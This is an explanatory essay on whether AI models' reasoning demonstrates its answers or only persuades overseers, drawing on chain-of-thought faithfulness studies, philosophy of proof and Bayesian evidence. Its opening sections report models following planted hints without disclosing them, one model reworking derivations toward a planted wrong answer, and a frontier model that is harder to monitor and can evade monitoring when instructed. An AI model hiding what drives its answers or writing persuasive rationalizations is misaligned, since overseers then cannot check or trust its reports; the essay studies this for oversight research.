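# Whether AI explanations prove a conclusion or only persuade people of it

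## What an AI model's explanation is, and what an overseer needs from it

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Further training turns it into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answers questions, writes software and usually gives some reasoning with its answers. An overseer, who may be a person or a weaker model checking a stronger one, then has to decide whether to accept an answer, often with little to go on except the reasoning. That reasoning may show anyone who checks it that a claim is true, or it may only make the reader believe the claim, and the two kinds can look alike.

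For example, a graduate chemistry exam might ask which of four compounds, A to D, a sequence of reactions yields. The right answer is C, but the overseer remembers only some school chemistry and couldn't work the problem. The overseer asks a model, which answers C and gives a page of reasoning about reagents and intermediates. A user can also ask the model to explain why the answer is A, B or D, and get a page for each in the same tone and vocabulary. At least three of the four pages must contain a mistake, because three reach wrong answers, and the overseer may not be able to find a mistake in any of them.

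Researchers routinely instruct models to argue for a given answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a prompt that names the answer and continues: "Provide a clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning that leads to this answer." The method in *More Bias, Less Bias* (2025) gives the model reasoning for every option before it chooses, which yields higher median accuracy than asking for the answer directly. Arguments for wrong options can therefore help a reader who can compare the arguments for every option, but an overseer usually sees only one.

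Questions of this sort are not rare. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, which experts wrote so that outsiders would have trouble guessing the answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve models whose weights anyone can download on these questions, and the best scored about 89 percent. Most people who consult such a model on such a question could not have produced the answer themselves. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes the same point about multistep derivations and audits of long schedules. The gap between model and user is wider with frontier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

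Training can affect how an assistant's explanations read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. The approved answers are mostly correct when raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. When they cannot, the training rewards whatever looks right to them, which may include fluent reasoning for a wrong answer. One known side effect is sycophancy, a drift towards what the user already believes. Young cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users had suggested. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) speculate that the same training explains why justifications of wrong answers persuade people, but their experiment did not vary the training.

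Newer "reasoning models" also go through training that rewards correct final answers to problems with known solutions. The reward doesn't depend on the text the model writes before its answer, so it favors good reasoning only to the extent that it helps the model reach the right answer.

### Traces, summaries and justifications

An explanation here means any text a model gives to support its answer. A model can produce this text in three ways, which differ in how closely the text is tied to the answer.

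A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is what a reasoning model writes before it answers. Each word of the trace becomes input for the words that follow, so the model can use the trace to solve problems it could not solve in one step, such as multiplying two long numbers. A summary of a trace is a separate text that is shorter and tidier. A justification written afterwards is written to support a finished answer, like the pages for A, B and D in the exam example.

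Users mostly do not see the trace. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what seem to be summaries. In their own experiment, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and the traces, GPT-4o-mini summarized the traces, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the justifications. Because V3 had no part in reaching R1's answers, its justifications could not be a record of how R1 reached them. Readers still rated the justifications more helpful than the traces for understanding how R1 reached its answers.

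An explanation can report how the model reached its answer, and it can give reasons to think the answer is true. "This matches a worked example in a textbook" is a report, while "The base removes this proton because the resulting ion is the most stable" is a reason. A single sentence may be meant as both, but it can succeed as one and fail as the other. A model may accurately report that it guessed, which gives the overseer no reason to believe the guess, or it may guess and then write a sound derivation that it didn't use to reach the answer.

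An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this in causal terms for reasoning traces. The question influences the answer through the written reasoning when a trace is faithful, and through a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning when it is not, however sensible the reasoning looks. Plausibility, or how right an explanation sounds to a reader, is a separate property, and Zhang and colleagues warn that explanations optimized for it may mislead.

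### Experiments on faithfulness

Nobody can yet read a model's full decision process from its internals, so experimenters introduce a known influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They altered prompts so that something irrelevant pointed to one option, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers in the worked examples, or the opinion of a supposed authority. The models' answers shifted towards that option, but according to Young, their explanations never mentioned the influence. These were earlier-generation models, which wrote out their reasoning only because they were prompted to.

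*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models. According to Young's description, it used multiple-choice questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a broad academic test, with six types of hint. A model answers each question with and without a hint. If its answer switches to the hinted option, the experimenters count the hint as an influence and check whether the trace acknowledges it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so an overseer should not treat length as a sign of candor. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they leveled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned the exploit less than 2 percent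 of the time.

Young repeated the exercise in 2026 on twelve models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The answer switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and 69.7 percent of the traces from those cases included an acknowledgment of the hint, with rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a broader criterion for acknowledgment. The criterion alone matters a good deal, since a second automatic classifier gave 82.6 percent overall on the same cases. A model can also switch to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint, and leaving the hint out of the trace is then not a fault. None of these percentages is therefore a definitive measure of a model's faithfulness, though omissions have turned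 up in every version of the test.

Two details of Young's results matter more to an overseer than the averages. Traces mentioned the hint in 79.4 percent of cases when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5 percent when it was presented as the model's own earlier choice. Most acknowledgments also appeared only in the trace. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers that users read. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An overseer who receives only the final answer, or a summary with the same omissions, misses most of the acknowledgments that the model wrote.

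A more favorable result concerns hints that take work to follow. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can be mere rationalization when the model could have settled its answer without writing anything, but that a computation too long to do silently has to be written out. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model, they took 60 GPQA questions that it could usually answer. The simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. The complex hint required the model to find the wrong answer through a small calculation, such as converting letters to numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after division by four.

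When given the simple hint, every model followed it without mentioning it more often than chance would explain. The excess over the rate at which each model picked that option without the hint ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, and was highest for GPT-5.5. When given the complex hint, most models followed it without mentioning it at close to the chance rate. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints, but almost always disclosed them in its traces. The experiment does not show whether the other models could not decode the hint or became less willing to use it once they had to spell it out. No one told the models to hide what they were doing.

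Dhoot and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-3, through its stages of training. After training to imitate example answers, it often derived the right answer, noticed the conflict with the planted one, and openly switched to the planted one ("I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why"). After the next stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it followed hints less often, but the share of followed hints that it didn't acknowledge rose from 43 to 57 percent. In some traces it reworked the derivation until it reached the planted answer. This is only one model family, and the preferences may not have come from human raters, but it is a recorded case of a model going from plain admission to made-up argument during ordinary training.

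Other 2026 work suggests that for easy decisions, a model often settles on its answer before it writes the trace. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites Mirtaheri and Belkin's finding that a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity before it has written any reasoning does as well at predicting the use of a hint as a monitoring model that reads the whole trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Boppana and colleagues, who found models that kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. Even when a trace does influence the answer, the model may not report it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), inserting extreme reasoning into traces reliably changed the answers, but Qwen3-8B disclosed the influence in 1 percent of cases, DeepSeek R1 in 5.1 percent and Qwen3-235B in 17.9 percent.

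The trend is also unfavorable. In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. On September 3 it said that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. Astra had more control over the contents of its chain of thought and was less likely to write down incriminating information. OpenAI added that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, that it had seen no sign of reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The finding therefore concerns what Astra can do when instructed, and does not show that its everyday explanations are false.

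Part of the outside concern was about Astra's design, a looped transformer that runs the same network layers repeatedly before producing the next word and so leaves more of the computation unwritten. The experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further. That worry fits the results on complex hints, where the protection came from a model's inability to work out the hint without writing out the steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, similarly reports that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written trace. Its researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models scale, though they call their two measures imperfect proxies.

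### When an overseer needs faithfulness

An unfaithful explanation can still establish its conclusion, because a valid proof is valid no matter how its author found it. Suppose the model picked C because a tag beside the question contained the letter C, and then wrote a derivation of C without mentioning the tag. If the overseer can check every step of the derivation and every step holds, the answer is C, despite the omission. So a demonstration, an argument whose checking rules out a false conclusion or makes one very improbable, does not need to be faithful. Zhang and colleagues build on this point when they look for "verifiability without transparency", meaning grounds for accepting a claim that require no access to the model's internal state and no reconstruction of how it produced the answer.

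Faithfulness would not be enough in any case. OLMo-3's open surrender to the planted answer was an accurate report, and the answer was wrong.

Now suppose that the tag said A and the model wrote a derivation of A that contains an error. An overseer who can find the error doesn't need the model to disclose that it used the tag, but the overseer from the exam example can't find it. For that overseer, the sentence "the metadata gives A as the answer" would have been the only usable warning, and the hint experiments measure how often such a sentence is missing. When people can't check the content, they rely on the process, much as a patient who can't judge a diagnosis asks whether the doctor looked at the scan, but an account of the process is evidence only if it is true.

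Faithfulness also matters when the claim is about the model itself, such as that it ran the tests, did not use the answer key, or has no aim other than the task. Some of these claims leave outside traces, such as a log of the tests, but a claim about the model's reasons has to be checked against its internals, and the available tests for that are too easy to pass. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a system that translates a model's internal state into a written description, and a second network that tries to rebuild the state from that description. A good reconstruction counts as a sign that the description is faithful. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, the descriptions scored 0.84. Dingeto then altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The method probably misses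 some claims that mattered, so 2 percent is a lower bound. But the general drift of a description was evidently enough to earn the high score, so a description could include a false detail and still score well.

### Two acceptance rates

We can count the results the same way whatever the overseer relies on. In a hypothetical example, an overseer reads explanations for 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones and accepts or rejects each.

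| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | 80 | 20 |
| **Answer is wrong** | 60 | 40 |

Here the overseer accepts 80 percent of right answers (the true-acceptance rate) and 60 percent of wrong answers (the false-acceptance rate). Discrimination is the first rate minus the second, here 20 percentage points. If it is zero, the overseer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

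Suppose a more fluent style of explanation raises the acceptance rates to 90 percent for right answers and 70 percent for wrong ones. The overseer now accepts more right answers but also ten more wrong ones, and discrimination is still 20 points. Counting only the right answers accepted would make this look like an improvement, so experiments on readers, such as that of Palod and colleagues, need to report both rates.

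Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, can also mislead, because it depends on how often the model is right. When the model is right half the time, the overseer in the table judges 60 percent of cases correctly. When it is right nine times in ten, the same overseer judges 76 percent correctly (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4). An overseer who accepts every answer unread would then judge 90 percent correctly, despite having a discrimination of zero.

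The false-acceptance rate also depends on where the wrong answers come from. In the exam example, they might be the model's ordinary mistakes or whichever of A, B and D is easiest to defend to someone with school chemistry. An overseer could catch most of the ordinary mistakes and still accept nearly every wrong answer that somebody chose because it was easy to defend.

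## How demonstrating a claim differs from persuading someone of it

In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates and Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, distinguish persuasion that gives knowledge from persuasion that gives only belief. Gorgias first says that rhetoric produces persuasion, and Socrates replies that teaching arithmetic does too. They agree that knowledge differs from belief because only belief can be false. Gorgias concedes that speeches in court produce belief without knowledge, and Socrates adds that no speaker could teach so many people about such important matters in a short time. Gorgias later accepts that an orator is more convincing than a doctor to ignorant people, but not to people who know medicine.

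Persuading someone of a claim here means raising their belief in it, whether or not it is true. A demonstration therefore also persuades a reader who follows it. It differs from other persuasion in that it could hardly have persuaded the same reader if the claim had been false.

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle calls a deduction a demonstration if grasping it is enough to give someone scientific knowledge. Its premises must be true, must not need proof themselves, and must be the causes of the conclusion. The learner must also know the premises beforehand, and know them better than the conclusion. A deduction can be valid without meeting these conditions, but then it isn't a demonstration. In the exam example, a derivation of answer A from a false premise about a reagent fails as a demonstration. A derivation of C from true premises also fails for an overseer who has to take those premises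 on the model's word.

The condition about causes is stricter than an overseer needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Medieval Theories of Demonstration* explains that Aristotle wanted knowledge of why something is so, and that a person can be quite certain of a truth without knowing why it is true. An overseer deciding whether to accept C only needs to know that C is true.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defines rhetoric, by contrast, as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in any given case. Those means include the speaker's apparent character, the audience's mood, and "the proof, or apparent proof" in the speech itself. Aristotle assumes that the hearers cannot follow a long chain of reasoning, and he advises speakers to leave out whatever the hearers will supply for themselves. He also wants speakers to be able to argue both sides of a question, so that they see the facts clearly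 and can refute an unfair opponent. He thinks this is fairly safe because true claims are, in practice, nearly always easier to prove and to believe. That is an empirical claim about audiences, and it may not hold for an overseer reading four equally fluent pages about A, B, C and D.

In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca took up Aristotle's subject and defended argument that is not proof. A formal proof either follows from its axioms or doesn't, but an argument in a courtroom or a parliament starts from what its audience already accepts and wins more or less support. Such an argument can still be reasonable or unreasonable. They use "convincing" for argument aimed at every reasonable person, whom they call the universal audience, and "persuading" for argument aimed at a particular audience. Aristotle had already observed that people mostly deliberate about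 things that could turn out either way, where proof is seldom available. A doctor's case for an operation may be excellent even though the patient can't check it the way they could check a sum, but the patient then has little protection if the doctor is mistaken or dishonest.

Immanuel Kant made a similar distinction in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). For Kant, holding something to be true is conviction if its grounds are valid for anyone who can reason, and persuasion if they lie only in the character of the person judging. The two feel the same to that person, so Kant's test is to explain the grounds to other people and see whether those grounds have the same effect on them. If very different people agree, the most likely reason is that the object is as they say.

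Kant claimed only that this test can expose a private illusion, and he noted that some illusions have causes in human nature. If a derivation of A misleads anyone with a school-level knowledge of chemistry, showing it to ten more of these readers will make the overseer more confident but no more accurate. Kant's other test, betting, has the same weakness, because it measures how firmly a person believes something and not whether it is true. Someone who asserts a claim boldly may bet one ducat on it but refuse to bet ten.

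### Arguments that need no trust in their author

Scott Alexander, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), describes the contrast in terms of which side a method helps. He calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for the side that is right. Documentaries, emotional appeals and violence are symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side. A health institute can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Alexander says debate favors the right side only if the participants argue in good faith and understand the issues, and even then it is slow and wins only partial victories.

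A symmetric method raises the acceptance rates of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, as the more fluent style did in the earlier example, while an asymmetric method widens the gap between the two rates. A debate that the true side wins 60 percent of the time is already asymmetric, but a demonstration has to favor the true side far more strongly than that, even when the false side has the better arguer.

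Mathematicians come closest to this standard, and Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, attributes this to the transferability of their proofs. A proof is transferable if an expert in the field can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, regardless of how the author came up with them. The reader can suspect the author of incompetence or fraud and still learn from the proof. *Deductive proofs* (2012), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, links transferability to the idea that a proof has a "built-in opponent", because its author has to write for someone who looks for a way to resist each step.

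Transferable proofs can have gaps. According to Easwaran, a set theorist may accept the remark that a result is a straightforward application of the axiom of choice, where an algebraist would want the details. This resembles Aristotle's advice to leave out what the audience will supply. Easwaran adds that the steps readers fill in must be valid as well as convincing, because a whole field can be wrong about which steps are valid. He gives early nineteenth-century analysis, the theory behind calculus, as an arguable example.

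Experimental results are not transferable in this sense, because readers have to trust that the scientist ran the experiment as described. In many sciences, the usual safeguard is that readers can repeat the experiment. Similarly, when an assistant says that it ran a program's tests and they all passed, the overseer can't check the claim by rereading it, but may be able to by running the tests again.

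### A working definition

An argument is a demonstration if checking it rules out a false conclusion, or makes one very improbable, no matter who wrote the argument. Unlike Aristotle's definition, this one doesn't require the argument to give the cause of its conclusion. It also allows a small chance of error, as long as an author who wants to deceive can't increase that chance.

Whether an argument holds is a separate question from whether a reader believes it, as simple claims about prime numbers show. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Suppose someone claims that 2,047 is not prime because 23 × 89 = 2,047. The argument holds, and a reader who checks the multiplication will believe it.

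A second proof of the same claim uses the product of 1,023 threes, which leaves a remainder of 1,565 when divided by 2,047. If 2,047 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 2,046, by a theorem of number theory. So 2,047 is not prime. This proof is as valid as the first, but a reader who does not know the theorem cannot follow it and may well refuse to believe it.

A bad argument can also persuade people. A page of confident prose about number theory, with no real working in it, might convince a reader that 2,053 is prime. The claim is true, but the page doesn't demonstrate it. The reader was convinced by the style and would have accepted the same page about 2,047, which is not prime. Some bad arguments persuade hardly anyone. An argument that 2,047 is prime because it ends in 7 would fail with most readers, since 27 also ends in 7 and is not prime.

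An argument is a demonstration only relative to a checker with certain knowledge, tools and time. The proof with the threes is a demonstration to a number theorist with a computer, and it would become one for the puzzled reader after some lessons. Socrates made the point about time when he said that nobody could instruct a jury quickly. A derivation of C may demonstrate the answer to a chemist who knows the reactions but only persuade an overseer who doesn't.

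Memorizing the steps is not enough either. Kant describes a student who has memorized every proof in a philosopher's system but cannot replace a definition when somebody disputes it, and calls him a plaster cast of a living man. Kant exempted mathematics because he thought a student could learn it only by using reason. Modern proofs make this exemption hard to defend. Dozens of mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a family of algebraic structures, in publications totaling about 10,000 pages. Easwaran reports that referees have checked all of it but no single person has been able to follow the whole proof.

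A topologist who needs a result from algebra will often take an algebraist's word for it, and an overseer can likewise ask a chemist to check the derivation of C. The overseer then has the chemist's testimony rather than a demonstration of their own. Relying on the chemist is still often worthwhile, because the chemist has no stake in the answer and the author of the derivation may have one.

### The four-color theorem

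In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem, which is that four colors are enough to color any map on a flat surface so that no two regions with a common border have the same color. They showed that if any map needed a fifth color, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. The computer checked each arrangement and found that the smallest such map could not contain it, so no map needs a fifth color. The calculations were far too long to do by hand.

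Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that it holds. Nobody had surveyed the part of the four-color theorem's proof that was done by computer. He concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on something like an experiment and had changed what they meant by "proof".

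One reply is that mathematicians have long relied on physical aids. A person who does a long calculation on paper trusts the paper to preserve the early results, and anyone who cites the classification of the simple groups trusts many colleagues. Easwaran replies more specifically that if the author publishes the program, a reader can examine it, run it, and check any part of the reasoning it produces. In many such programs, each intermediate state stands for a mathematical sentence that follows from earlier ones, unlike the stages of a chemical experiment. He still regards computer proofs as borderline cases, and journals seem to have treated them that way too. When Thomas Hales submitted a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture to the *Annals of Mathematics*, refereeing took several years and the journal accepted only the part that didn't depend on the computer.

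Tymoczko was right that the proof of the theorem depended on a machine working properly, but so does much reliable knowledge. If undetected faults are rare enough, a reader who understands the program and runs it on their own computer has a demonstration in the sense defined here, while other readers rely on testimony. Proof assistants, which are programs that check each logical step, have since reduced how much a reader who runs the program has to trust.

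### The Miller–Rabin primality test

Computers can test whether a very large number is prime by a method that Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980. The proof about the threes was one round of it. For a number n that is one less than a multiple of four, as 2,047 is, a round has three steps:

1. Choose a base, which is a whole number smaller than n.
2. Raise the base to the power (n − 1)/2.
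3. Divide by n and look at the remainder.

If n is prime, the remainder is 1 or n − 1. Any other remainder proves that n is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors. (For other odd numbers, a round takes a few more steps.) A composite number can pass a round with some bases, but Rabin proved that it passes with at most a quarter of them. If the tester chooses k bases at random, a composite number therefore passes all k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for ten rounds.

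This is the chance that a composite number passes, not the chance that a number that passes is composite. Suppose that only one in a thousand of the numbers tested is prime. For each prime there are then 999 composites, each with a chance of up to 1 in 1,048,576 of passing, so up to about one in a thousand of the numbers that pass may be composite. Easwaran shows that this is easy to fix, because the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the claim. Ten more rounds reduce that limit to about one in a billion.

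The more serious problem is that the author can choose the bases. Suppose an author publishes ten rounds for 2,047, which is 23 × 89, using the bases 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. The arithmetic is correct, and the number passes every round. This is because 2 to the eleventh power is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2,047. Since 1,023 is a multiple of 11, raising 2 to the power 1,023 also leaves 1, and the same holds for every power of 2. The number passes with only 242 of its 2,046 possible bases, and the author picked ten of those. With ten bases chosen at random, it would pass every round less than once in a billion attempts.

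Easwaran concludes that the published test is not transferable, because a reader has to trust that the author chose the bases at random. An agreed list of bases, such as successive digits of pi, doesn't fully solve the problem, because an author who only needs some prime from a large set can search the set for a composite number that passes with those bases.

Easwaran's argument was a reply to *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis, 2002), which examines why mathematicians establish results only by deductive proof. Fallis argued that they have no good reason to reject a test with a chance of error below one in a billion while accepting enormous proofs that almost certainly contain mistakes. In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) replied to Easwaran that probabilistic proofs are transferable on any suitable definition. Fallis later argued, in *Probabilistic proofs and the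 collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, that transferability matters to mathematicians as a community but does not explain why they completely reject probabilistic proofs.

Much of this dispute is about what mathematical journals should accept, which an overseer doesn't need to settle. Easwaran grants that readers can rerun the test with random numbers from a source they trust, and objects only that they would then have a different proof from the author's. That difference doesn't matter to an overseer. Ten or twenty rounds of the test demonstrate the claim if the overseer draws the bases, but the same calculations only persuade if the author supplies them.

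### Whether checking is only being convinced

The distinction between demonstrating and persuading assumes that checking a step is different from finding it convincing. David Hume challenged this assumption in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), arguing that the rules of mathematics may be certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. A mathematician who has just found a proof doesn't fully trust it, and gains confidence by going over it again and by winning the approval of friends. For the mathematician, then, the conclusion is only probable. Hume added that our estimate of our own reliability is also uncertain, as is our estimate of that estimate, and that these repeated doubts eventually leave nothing of the original belief.

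Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows a related difficulty in a single step of reasoning. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, that if the premises are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, adds it to the list of premises, and still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs another statement to connect the longer list to the conclusion, and so on without end. Adding statements can't force anyone to draw an inference. At some point the reader has to see that the conclusion follows, and someone reading a bad argument may have the same experience.

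Aristotle had dealt with a similar regress about premises. Some of his contemporaries held that nothing is really known, because every premise needs a proof whose premises need proofs in turn. He answered that some knowledge does not come from demonstration. One could likewise answer that we know some inferences are valid without demonstrating it, but an objector could still say that a demonstration only persuades people one small step at a time.

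Even if checking is just one way of being convinced, an overseer can still tell demonstration from persuasion, because they differ in how often they mislead. Hardly anyone who works through 23 × 89 comes to believe that the result is 2,147 instead of 2,047, however skilled the person who claims it. But many readers might accept a fluent page about reagents whether it argued for A or for C. Checking seldom convinces people of false claims, and they can measure how seldom by trying it on claims they already know from another source to be true or false.

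We can also use error rates to answer the second part of Hume's argument. If I think I get one sum in a hundred wrong, but I'm unsure of that figure, the true rate could be higher or lower. My doubts make the estimate less precise, but they don't steadily reduce my confidence in the sum towards zero.

Repeated checking can lower the rate of missed errors, as Hume's mathematician found. Suppose each reader misses a certain false step 5 percent of the time. If three readers make their mistakes independently, all three miss it in one case out of 8,000. But careful readers sometimes reject correct steps too. If a reader wrongly objects to 1 percent of correct steps, a correct argument of 100 steps gets through without objection only about 37 percent of the time. An overseer who wants few false acceptances may therefore have to reject many true claims.

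The reply has two drawbacks. It turns the line between demonstration and persuasion into a threshold, and it requires somebody to decide what counts as very improbable. One in a million clearly qualifies and four in ten clearly doesn't, but many checks that people use fall in between.

The other problem is that the error rate has to hold for the steps the overseer will actually encounter, and a dishonest author will put the mistake in whichever step readers check worst. Readers with the same training also tend to miss the same mistakes. If, as Easwaran suggests, analysts before Cauchy all trusted some invalid kinds of inference, a result three of them had approved was hardly safer than one approved by a single analyst.

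## How much a convincing explanation counts as evidence

An overseer who finds the page defending C convincing may have good reason to believe C, or hardly any. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the amount. It is simplest to state in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing explanation, given true) / P(convincing explanation, given false)

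Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio. If the overseer accepts an answer whenever its explanation is convincing, the top of the fraction is the true-acceptance rate and the bottom is the false-acceptance rate.

With four options and no useful chemistry, the overseer starts at 25 percent for C, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose a model can write a page that convinces this overseer for 95 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is about 1.6, so a convincing page raises the probability of C only to about 35 percent. For example, among 400 pages that each defend an option picked at random, 100 defend right answers and 300 defend wrong ones. The overseer finds 95 of the first group and 180 of the second convincing, so only 95 of the 275 convincing pages defend right answers. If just 1 percent of the pages for wrong answers convinced the overseer, 95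 of 98 convincing pages would defend right answers, or about 97 percent, even though the page for C could be word for word the same.

An unconvincing page is also evidence, and in this example the overseer learns more from it than from a convincing one. If the overseer is convinced by 95 percent of the pages for right answers and 60 percent of those for wrong ones, the overseer rejects 5 percent and 40 percent of them, respectively. A rejection therefore lowers the probability of C from 25 to 4 percent.

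The likelihood ratio can change while discrimination stays the same. The more fluent style in the earlier example left discrimination at 20 points but lowered the ratio from 1.33 (80 to 60) to 1.29 (90 to 70), so each acceptance became slightly weaker evidence. A very strict overseer who accepts 20.2 percent of right answers and 0.2 percent of wrong ones also has a discrimination of 20 points, but the ratio is 101. That overseer's acceptances are excellent evidence, but the overseer rejects about four in five right answers.

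The overseer can also ask for the other three pages. If all four are equally convincing, every option returns to 25 percent. If only the page for C is convincing, the probability of C rises to about 81 percent, assuming that the pages succeed or fail independently. The rates are still 95 and 60 percent, but the overseer now knows that the model failed to write convincing pages for A, B and D.

All of this assumes that someone told the model which option to defend. If the model chose C itself, its choice is evidence for C even before the overseer reads the explanation. The best model in Young's tests got about 89 percent of such questions right, so an overseer who knows this starts with an 89 percent probability that C is correct, instead of 25 percent. The false-acceptance rate is then the share of the model's own mistakes that come with a convincing explanation. If that share is 60 percent,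 a convincing explanation raises the probability from 89 to about 93 percent, and most of the overseer's confidence comes from the model's record.

The evidence is weakest if the model, or its user, can choose which wrong answer to defend. If each of three wrong options has a 60 percent chance of yielding a convincing page, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. The right answer has a 95 percent chance, so the ratio is 95 to 94, and a convincing page is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

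### Filtered evidence

A model that defends an assigned answer also chooses which facts to mention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, analyzed such selection in two essays. *The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make it more or less likely that a box has the diamond. The boxes' owners bid for the services of a "clever arguer", and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet, then fills the space above with every sign that favors B.

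Yudkowsky says the arguer's conclusion was fixed when he wrote it down. Any connection it had with the boxes came from the bidding, and nothing he later wrote above it could strengthen that connection. *The Bottom Line* contrasts him with a curious inquirer, who first lists the signs on both boxes and then estimates an 85 percent chance that B has the diamond. Her estimate depended on the signs, so it carries information about the boxes.

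The arguer's statements are all true, and a blue stamp does make a diamond more likely, but how much they should sway the listener depends on how the arguer chose them. The sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to favor heads by two to one or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

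The arithmetic supports his claim. If the speaker decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the probability that the coin favors heads is 89 percent. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6 percent. If the speaker names three heads whenever there are at least three, the probability is about 59 percent, since even a coin that favors tails usually gives at least three heads in ten flips.

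The listener should therefore treat the speaker's choice of what to say as part of the evidence. Even if every statement about the reagents on the page for A is correct, an overseer still needs to ask how easily a model told to defend A could have found such statements if A were wrong.

Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* points out that people who already know both sides of a dispute have no reason to suspect that an opponent's argument hides something new, so for them the stamp on the box is simply evidence. The concern about hidden evidence applies most to people who hear an argument for the first time and from only one side, as overseers usually do.

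A blogger's reply, *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023), argues that even a committed arguer gives the listener some evidence. A convincing argument takes work, and for many false claims an ordinary arguer can't produce one. A convincing argument is therefore more likely to exist if the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is above 1. dkl9 adds that people who are easily convinced of false claims are "convinced by the wrong things." The reply is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because he denies only that the arguer's choice of conclusion is evidence. The size of the ratio depends on the arguer and the listener, and it may be close to 1 when a fluent model is arguing to an overseer who knows only school chemistry.

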